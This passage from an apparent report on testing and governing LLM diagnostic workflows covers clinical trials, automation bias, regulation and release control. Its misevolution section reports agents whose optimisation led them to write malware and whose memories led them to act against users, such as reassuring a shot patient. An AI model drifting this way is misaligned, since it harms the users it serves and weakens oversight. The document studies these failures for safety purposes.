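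A physician watched every chat by video and had to stop it if someone was at risk of harm, if the patient became very distressed, if AMIE's replies could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data before continuing.

No chat had to be stopped, but by the $3/n$ rule, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The supervisor clarified or corrected something three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

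AMIE listed the final diagnosis first for 56% of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, among the first three for 75%, and among the first seven for 90%, counting very close answers as correct. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists of diagnoses and the doctors'. The doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

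AMIE's measured accuracy may be too high because the doctors received its list before the appointment, which a silent trial would have prevented. Eight weeks after the appointment, a panel established each final diagnosis from the patient's chart without seeing AMIE's output. But the same doctors had written in those charts, and some may have recorded a diagnosis because AMIE suggested it, which would then have counted as a correct answer. In 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these. This could reflect AMIE's influence on the charts, or these illnesses may have been simpler.

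A system can also fail in early use because staff stop using it. NDTV's *China Just Let AI Run An Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* (2026) reports on a Beijing clinic built around AI where, five months into the trial, staff used the AI in only 41 of 1,113 examinations. After the researchers made it faster and reduced the number of clicks, use rose but remained under a quarter, at 259 of 1,126 examinations.

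### The two Penda Health studies

The strongest evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Penda built a tool, AI Consult, that checks the patient's record at several points during a visit. It returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge. It runs on GPT-4o, with prompts that Penda's staff wrote and tuned by hand. AI Consult is closer to one model called repeatedly than to a workflow with specialised nodes.

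*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the introduction of AI Consult at Penda's clinics. Penda gave access to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. For the rest, AI Consult ran without showing its warnings, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later formal trial in the same clinics that measured patient outcomes.

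| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians | 106 in 15 clinics | 103 in 16 clinics |
| Size | About 39,600 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main measure | Errors found by physicians in the notes of 5,666 visits | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without, no significant difference |

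(The first paper's abstract gives 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.)

The reduction in diagnostic errors amounts to one fewer visit with an error in every 18. That is a large effect, but the physicians judged it from the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make care look better than it was. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Automatic grading may also overstate the benefit. When GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of notes, its ratings showed a 19% reduction in diagnostic errors, compared with 16% in the physicians' ratings.

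The second study counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was a little higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), and a ratio below 1 favours the tool. The adjustment accounts for the clinic and the clinician, and the clinics contributed very different proportions of patients to the two groups. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 from the AI group, while another contributed 401 and 1,088. If failure rates differ between clinics, this imbalance could explain why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions. The apparent benefit therefore depends on the statistical model.

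The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, because it was only large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for any decision aid. With the same method, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 42,000 patients, between four and five times as many.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits again found better notes with AI Consult. The odds that they rated the recorded diagnosis as appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. But clinicians could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may come from the model's own text. Most of the patients had infections or fevers, and many such illnesses get better regardless of what clinicians write in the notes.

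The control group may also have made unusually few errors. The first study's rollout of AI Consult ended four days before the trial began, so some control clinicians had probably used the tool for weeks. During that rollout, the share of visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors that caused warnings. If they kept those habits, the trial would underestimate how much the tool helps clinicians who have never used it.

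The safety results were reassuring but limited. An independent board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital. According to later simulations, detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

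### Testing the doctor and the workflow together

In both studies, the thing that helps or harms a patient is the clinician's decision after seeing the output, so a trial has to test the clinician and the system as one unit. Suppose the workflow is right in a share $a$ of cases. The doctor makes the right diagnosis with probability $r$ after right advice and $w$ after wrong advice. Together they are right in

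$$a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

of cases. Take an invented doctor who is right 80% of the time alone, 95% after right advice and 25% after wrong advice. With a workflow that is right in 85% of cases, the pair reaches 84.5%. With one that is right in 75%, it reaches only 77.5%, and the doctor would do better without it. The break-even point is about 79%.

By the same formula, raising the first workflow's accuracy from 85% to 88% adds 2.1 points to the pair's accuracy. Helping the doctor resist wrong advice, so that $w$ rises from 25% to 40%, adds 2.25 points without changing the workflow. A search that scores only the workflow can't find this second improvement.

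Giving doctors an accurate model often does not make their decisions more accurate. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians were given written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Having clinicians work with the model in a set sequence may help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the accuracy of those who did this did not differ significantly from that of the model alone, which was right 90% of the time.

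The newest randomised result comes from ALLIANCE, a trial of Prof. Valmed, a diagnostic system that European regulators have cleared. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 82 physicians from seven hospitals worked on difficult rheumatology cases. In the group given Prof. Valmed, the physicians' top diagnosis was right in 22.2% of cases before they consulted the system and in 33.3% afterwards. The control group improved about as much with ordinary search tools, from 23.3% to 35.0%. Physicians using Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds in the control group.

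On its own, Prof. Valmed was also right in 33.3% of the cases, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* (2026). The physicians were therefore no more accurate than the system, and its only advantage over a search engine was speed, which could still be useful in a busy clinic. But the cases were written scenarios and, as RheumNow points out, the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

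#### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions and chosen a high error rate, so these figures don't predict what happens in a real clinic. They do suggest that having an experienced doctor check the workflow's final output is a weaker safeguard than one might expect.

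In the Penda trial, which took place in live care, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice behind red warnings and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and 4.2% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4%. Since so little of the advice was unsafe, the main problem must have been that clinicians didn't follow good advice.

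Copying may also be rarer in practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but such a test would miss a few cases in which doctors accepted a wrong suggestion.

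#### Explanations and displayed disagreement

Doctors may still trust a wrong answer when the workflow explains how it reached it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This is plausible, since a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that most studies have mainly measured whether the model's diagnosis was correct and neglected how its explanation influenced the physician.

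Showing disagreement between models looks more promising. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average rating that three models from different families gave the recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

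The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. It also had an error in every second case, which makes any warning more useful than it would be in a clinic. The use of different model families matters for a workflow because three nodes that share a backbone model can agree on the same mistake, and a green light based on their agreement would encourage the doctor to accept it.

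A developer can measure $r$ and $w$ before the workflow is used with patients. Doctors work through stored cases in the workflow's real interface, and a program randomly selects which cases come with a wrong answer. The test uses stored cases because planting errors in live care would be unethical. Comparing two versions of the interface this way might take a few dozen doctors one afternoon.

### Are full trials too slow?

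Developers sometimes object that a randomised trial is pointless for software that changes every month, because the tested version will be obsolete before the results appear. The Penda trial, for example, tested GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025 but was published in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. Agweyu and colleagues describe the result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer versions to do better.

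But the trial was quick. Enrolling 9,691 patients took twelve weeks, follow-up took two more, and the team had initial results in late July 2025. Most of the delay came between then and publication. A clinic network with enough patients can therefore finish a trial before the model is replaced, provided that the tool is already part of the medical record and the outcome appears within days. Melanoma is harder to study this way because it is rare and a missed case may take months to surface.

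Some of a trial's findings also still apply after the underlying model is replaced. A stronger model wouldn't by itself make clinicians read a warning, and the 2% failure rate under usual care would still determine how large the next trial has to be.

Not every use needs a full trial. Suppose the skin workflow only changes the order in which a dermatologist looks at photographs, and the dermatologist still sees all of them within two days. The worst error is then a two-day delay, so testing on outside records, a silent trial, a period of supervised use and monitoring are probably enough. If the workflow instead tells a family doctor that a patient needs no referral, a wrong answer can leave a melanoma untreated for a year. That use warrants a study with several hundred melanomas, followed by a randomised comparison.

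Evidence from only the early stages is limited because those stages measure stand-ins for patients' health. At Penda, better notes and fewer recorded errors did not lead to a detectable fall in treatment failures. A hospital that has completed only the first three stages can say that its workflow is accurate and that supervisors saw no harm, but not yet that patients do better.

The most reasonable compromise is to run one randomised trial for each high-risk use, then send later versions back to the earlier stages depending on how much has changed. Monitoring can then look for harms too rare for the trial to detect. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, so routine use would reach 100,000 visits in about 100 days. If a small random share of clinicians worked without the tool during that time, the clinics could still fairly compare care with and without it.

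## Controlling changes to a workflow already in use

A trial tests one version of a workflow, but reasons to change that version soon arise. Providers release better backbone models, guidelines change, and the search program can always generate another graph. A developer and a hospital can respond in three ways.

| Arrangement | Who approves a change | What evidence they see | Which version treated a patient |
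|---|---|---|---|
| Search once and freeze | Whoever approved the original, since any change means starting again | The full validation, once | The same one for everybody |
| Search offline and release reviewed versions | A named team, plus the regulator if the change goes beyond an agreed plan | Old and new versions compared on the same cases | The version number in the patient's record |
| Let the system change itself in use | Nobody approves single changes, only the rule for making them | Tests of that rule, then monitoring | Only a snapshot taken for each patient can show this |

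AI devices have normally been frozen. Healthcare Dive described those on the US market at the end of 2024 as "locked", meaning that the algorithm can't adapt. A workflow is harder to lock than a single classifier because its backbone model may run on a provider's servers. If the provider updates that model under the same name, the workflow changes even though nobody at the hospital touched it. The developer therefore has to keep the workflow on one exact model version and find out how long the provider will keep that version running.

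A system that changes itself is the hardest kind to supervise. EvoClinician, for example, can revise its prompt rules and memory after every case. In a clinic that sees 40 patients a day, 250 days a year, such a system could go through 10,000 versions a year. Testing each version on 200 cases, at four one-cent calls per case, would cost \$80,000. The larger problems are that the 200 cases would no longer be a useful test set after 10,000 uses, and that no clinician could read all the results.

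### What a rising score can hide

The best evidence that an automated search can damage behaviour outside its objective comes from programming. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for a system's changes to itself that lead to unintended or harmful behaviour. (They are not the Shao and colleagues who ran AFlow on medical questions.) They started AFlow, the tree search over workflows, with a single node that writes code and let it improve the workflow for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems, using Qwen2.5-72B as the backbone model. They then gave the first and final workflows 160 requests for harmful software, none of which had been used in the search.

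The original workflow refused 58 of the requests (36.3%), while the optimised one refused 9 (5.6%). The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Nothing in the final graph looked dangerous. It made three independent attempts at each problem, and a last node chose among the answers. The node preferred the most complete answer, which helps on programming problems because that answer is often right. On harmful requests, this preference led it to choose working malware over a harmless imitation. When the team instructed the node to pay attention to safety, refusals rose only to 21 of 160.

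Choosing between attempts may not explain the whole fall in the refusal rate. If the three attempts were independent and the last node picked a refusal only when all three were refusals, the rate would be $0.363^3$, or about 4.8%, close to what the team measured. But the team ran the model at a low temperature, so the three attempts should have been much alike, and a request refused once would usually be refused three times. Prompts rewritten by the search may also have made the model more compliant.

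The same thing could happen to referrals in a clinic. Suppose a skin workflow answers "refer" for 40% of difficult lesions, and a search changes it to make three attempts instead of one, then adds a node that picks the most specific diagnosis. If the attempts are independent, only 6.4% of difficult lesions are still referred, because all three attempts must answer "refer". An objective that counts only correct diagnoses wouldn't penalize the lost referrals, and the extra guesses that happen to be right would raise the score.

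The size of such an effect in medicine is unknown. The result concerns malware requests, tested on one optimised workflow and one model that is now old and that complied with most harmful requests even before the search. Declining to write malware is also a different skill from recognising an uncertain diagnosis. A diagnostic search might reduce referrals by more or less than this, or not at all if its objective includes them. Developers can still use the same method in medicine by choosing behaviours that the objective leaves out and measuring them before and after the search.

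#### Sudden changes through memory

Shao and colleagues also tested systems that learn from stored experience. In a 100-round customer service simulation, safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds please customers. This single case seems to have caused the collapse, though the timing is rough because the team measured safety only every ten rounds, with ten questions each time. A hospital that checks a self-changing workflow once a month could miss a change like this for weeks.

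In another test, the team wrote 40 histories from sales, service, medicine and finance in which an action had earned good feedback. Leading models repeated the rewarded action against the user's interests in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the stored history. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The histories were written to provoke this error, so the rate is weak evidence of how often it would happen in clinics. Telling the models to treat memories as references lowered the share of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

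*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, covers newer models and concludes that such reminders give only superficial protection. It examines changes to memory and tools but not workflows found by automated search, so the AFlow result has still not been tested on current models.

### The US change control plan

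In the United States, the first question is whether the workflow is a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption doesn't cover software intended to analyse a medical image. A workflow that diagnoses skin photographs is therefore a device. One that reads only text could be exempt if it meets all four of the law's criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one criterion is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

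The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its reading of these criteria in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency didn't ask for public comment and that the text doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence. Developers of searched graphs have to work out for themselves what the criteria require. A complete trace of seven nodes may still be too long for a doctor to check during an appointment. If a text-only workflow is exempt, the FDA won't review changes to it in advance, so the developer and the hospital have to.

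For devices, a change control plan lets the manufacturer make agreed changes without a new application for each one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved high-risk device generally needs a supplementary application unless the change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the August 2025 edition keeps them.

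| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for the skin workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, its reason and its limits | Move the referral threshold between 1% and 4% |
| Modification protocol | Data, test methods, pass marks and update procedure | Melanoma sensitivity within 1 point of the original on untouched cases |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | A higher threshold means fewer referrals but may miss more melanomas |

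One of the agency's hypothetical examples is similar to this workflow. A manufacturer has software that analyses skin lesions and a plan to support more cameras. It can add two smartphones that meet the plan's camera specifications without submitting a new application, but it must submit one to add a heat-sensitive camera or to offer the software directly to patients.

#### Could a graph search fit?

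A predetermined change control plan almost certainly couldn't cover an open-ended search. FDA recommends "a limited number of modifications", each specific enough to test, and asks for a reason for every change to a model's architecture. A plan to adopt whatever the search finds doesn't describe a specific modification, and people look for the reason for a change only after the search has found that it raises the score. None of the guidance's six examples involves a graph of language-model calls, so the boundary is a matter of interpretation.

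A search over a short list of edits has a better chance. The plan could name four optional edits, such as a second describing node or a new wording for one prompt within a fixed output format. Four edits, each on or off, give 16 possible graphs, few enough to examine one by one, but ten edits give 1,024. The impact assessment has to cover how the edits affect one another, which soon becomes impossible to do by reading as the list grows.

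The protocol also needs to limit how many candidates reach the final test. Suppose an unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests 20 unsafe candidates with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The developer can avoid this by sending only one candidate per release to the test set. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent repeated use of test data from biasing the results, and recommends that they record any change that fails testing and not implement it.

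Each new version should be compared with the original as well as with its predecessor. If each release is allowed to lose one point of sensitivity against the one before, five releases can lose five points and still pass every test.

The agency will consider software that updates itself if the manufacturer sets clear boundaries for the automatic changes, and it advises discussing these beforehand. A plan could conceivably cover a threshold that adjusts itself between 1% and 4%, but it is hard to imagine one covering a system that writes its own nodes. If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the government can seize it.

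*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the 2025 edition of the guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new application. The guidance isn't binding. FDA has included a broader document on managing AI devices throughout their life in its list of planned final guidance.

### European and British rules

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires an independent organisation, the notified body, to assess most diagnostic software. Manufacturers have to tell that body about substantial changes they plan and may need its approval. The Regulation as adopted has no counterpart to the American plan, but the AI Act does. Under Article 43 of the Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn in use doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider defined and documented the change at the first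 assessment. As in the United States, an open-ended graph search doesn't qualify, because nobody can document in advance a graph that the search has yet to find.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Until then, changes to a diagnostic workflow fall mainly under the Medical Device Regulation.

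The AI Act will also require high-risk systems to log events, and hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for skin cancer, because a melanoma that the workflow missed may take a year to be found.

British policy on planned changes is less detailed. According to Medmarc's *FDA Guidance on AI Medical Devices*, the UK regulator (MHRA) joined the FDA and Health Canada in August 2025 in issuing five principles for change control plans. Plans should be focused, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent and oriented to the device's whole life. A focused plan is limited to clearly defined, verifiable changes, which again excludes an open-ended search. The principles are not a route to approval, and a plan authorised in the United States may not cover the same change in Britain.

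### One release: skipping the specialist

Suppose the skin workflow in use has a specialist node, a model call whose prompt deals only with melanoma and its lookalikes. An offline search produces a candidate version that skips this node in "easy" cases, where the image search returns five pictures with the same harmless diagnosis. The node often raises false alarms about ordinary moles, and skipping it in these cases avoids 30 needless referrals per 1,000 lesions on the validation set.

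If 6,000 of 10,000 patients a year skip a one-cent call, the clinic saves only \$60 in computing, so the case for the release rests on the 300 referrals it avoids. Under the penalties used earlier, 0.5 for a referral and 20 for a missed melanoma, avoiding 300 referrals offsets 7.5 missed melanomas. With 100 melanomas a year, the branch would still improve the objective if it missed seven more of them, which most dermatologists would not accept. The release therefore needs a limit on new missed melanomas that applies however large the gains elsewhere.

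#### Comparing the graphs

The team starts with the differences between the old and new graphs, marked with minus and plus signs:

```
  Photo --> Describe
  Photo --> ImageSearch
  Describe --> Specialist
  Specialist --> Decide
- ImageSearch --> Specialist
+ ImageSearch -->|labels differ| Specialist
+ ImageSearch -->|five alike, harmless| Decide
```

The specialist runs only when both of its inputs arrive. A reviewer following the new path notices that the written description reaches the deciding node only through the specialist. In easy cases, the deciding node would receive five labels and nothing about the patient's own lesion, so it could only copy the label. The problem did not show in the validation score because the label was usually right. The team adds an edge from the describing node to the deciding node, and the corrected version becomes the candidate. The comparison also has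 to cover the prompts, model version and image collection, since a change to any of them can matter more than a change to an edge.

#### Fixed safety cases and subgroups

Next, both versions run on 300 biopsied melanomas that the search has never used, including ones without pigment and ones under nails. The old version flags 276 and the new one flags 270. The new version sent all six of the newly missed melanomas through the shortcut because they resemble harmless moles, which are the cases the specialist node was meant to catch. The new version therefore fails the test, regardless of its overall accuracy.

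The team tightens the condition so that a lesion takes the shortcut only if the description also reports an even colour and a regular border. It tests this version on a second set of 300 melanomas, because the first set influenced the design. This time the new version misses none that the old one caught. By the $3/n$ rule, the true share of newly missed melanomas could still be about 1%, or one patient a year in this clinic.

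The safety set should include cases that test behaviour accuracy doesn't measure. For example, the workflow should ask for another photograph if the first is blurred, and refer the patient if the disease is not on its list.

Subgroup results come from a separate test set of 2,000 lesions:

| Patients | Lesions | Errors corrected | New errors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 1,800 | 45 | 9 | +36 |
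| Darker skin | 200 | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| All | 2,000 | 46 | 16 | +30 |

Overall accuracy rises by 1.5 points, but it falls by 3 points for patients with darker skin. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to one about 7% of the time, so the drop would not be significant by the conventional standard. Before a release, the developer should instead have to show that no group loses more than an agreed margin. After reading the seven cases, the team suspects that the search returns five poor matches that happen to agree because the image collection has few pictures of darker skin. The team then requires the matches to be close and repeats both tests on fresh cases.

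#### Silent run, approval and monitoring

If this version passes, it runs silently alongside the old one for four weeks. At 40 patients a day, that covers 800 patients over 20 working days and costs at most \$32. About eight of them will have a melanoma, too few to test for rare misses. But the run can show, for instance, that two thirds of live cases take the shortcut when only half of the test cases did, because an ordinary clinic sees more routine moles. A dermatologist reviews every case in which the versions disagree, without knowing which version gave which answer.

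A named person at the developer and a clinician responsible for safety at the hospital then approve or reject the release. They should see the graph comparison, every new error on the safety cases, the subgroup table, the disagreements from the silent run and the number of candidates the search tried. The language model that proposed the change should have no part in approving it. If the US plan lists this branch and the tests followed the plan's protocol, the manufacturer documents the change and can release it. If the plan doesn't list the branch, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation, because skipping a melanoma check could significantly affect safety.

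After the release, biopsy results will arrive too late to be the only warning of a problem. The specialist node can therefore continue to run in the background on the cases that now skip it, about 27 a day, for a total of 27 cents. The team logs its answers, and every few days a dermatologist reviews those that disagree with the workflow's. Before the release, the team agrees on what will trigger a return to the old version, such as one confirmed melanoma that the specialist node would have caught, or more than 75% of cases skipping the node.

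#### Returning to the old version

Shao and colleagues recommend an audit log that nobody can alter and a tested way to return to a version known to be safe. The test matters because the old graph is of little use if the provider has withdrawn its backbone model or the image collection has changed since. The developer should restore the complete old version once before the release to check that it works.

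Restoring the old version protects future patients but doesn't help those already sent home. Suppose the team discovers a fault after 30 working days, when about 800 of 1,200 patients have taken the shortcut. Running the old version on those 800 patients' photographs costs \$32 and shows whom it would have referred, so the clinic can call them back. FDA similarly asks manufacturers whether they will rerun stored patient data after an update and tell patients about important differences.

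This works only if each patient's record contains:

- the version number, which must identify the whole frozen workflow and not only its graph;
- the path that the case took through the graph;
- the output that the clinician saw, and what the clinician then did;
- for a system with memory, the stored lessons that it retrieved.

US rules require manufacturers to keep their quality records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release.

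### Who is responsible for a change

Responsibility should lie with whoever could have prevented the harm. The developer knows the graph, chose the objective and ran the tests, so a branch that skips a needed check is mainly the developer's fault. The hospital knows whether its patients and cameras resemble those in the tests, and it decides when to install a release. It is therefore responsible if it turns on a version without a silent run, or leaves one on after the agreed alarm goes off.

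Clinicians have the least control over changes to a workflow. A doctor who sees only "harmless mole, 94%" can't tell that the specialist node didn't run, and even experienced doctors often accept wrong advice. Holding the doctor responsible for the final decision doesn't protect the patient if the interface hides what changed. Showing the version number and a line such as "assessed without the melanoma check" would help. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will show the version next to the output and whether users will be able to decline an update.

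Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. A hospital that lets a search program add nodes to a purchased workflow could therefore become responsible for the whole product, probably without having the developer's test data. The contract should state who may change the workflow.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by its update, and also for failing to supply an update needed for safety. No court seems to have ruled on an automatically designed diagnostic workflow yet, so it is unclear how judges would divide liability.

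### When freezing does harm

Liability for missing updates reflects a real problem, because a workflow that isn't updated can go out of date. One left unchanged since 2021 would have had little information about mpox, which spread worldwide in 2022, and might have misdiagnosed its rash as chickenpox. Treatments, scanners and referral guidelines change too. Zhu and colleagues give such drift in clinical data as a main reason for building systems that can improve themselves.

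The harm from delaying an update to test it can be compared with the expected harm from releasing it untested. Suppose 20 of a clinic's 1,000 monthly patients have a new disease, and the frozen workflow misses all of them. Two months of testing would then mean 40 wrong diagnoses. Releasing the update untested would avoid those, but suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it has a fault that harms 50 patients a month and takes six months to find. The expected harm is $0.2\times 50\times 6 = 60$ patients, so testing is the better choice if it catches the fault. If testing took four months, it would mean 80 wrong diagnoses, and releasing the update immediately would be better.

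The numbers are invented, but they show why the speed of testing affects safety. A developer who has to collect 300 melanomas for each test will either release late or skip the test, while one who keeps the safety cases, subgroup labels and silent-run software ready can test a release in weeks.

A change control plan helps least with new diseases, where freezing the workflow does the most harm. In another of FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer whose software finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays wants to add detection of collapsed lungs. It has to apply again, even though the new function is just as accurate. Adding mpox to a rash workflow could well require a new application too. In the meantime, the hospital can leave the graph unchanged, warn its doctors that the workflow doesn't recognise mpox, and send every patient with a new blistering rash straight to a clinician.
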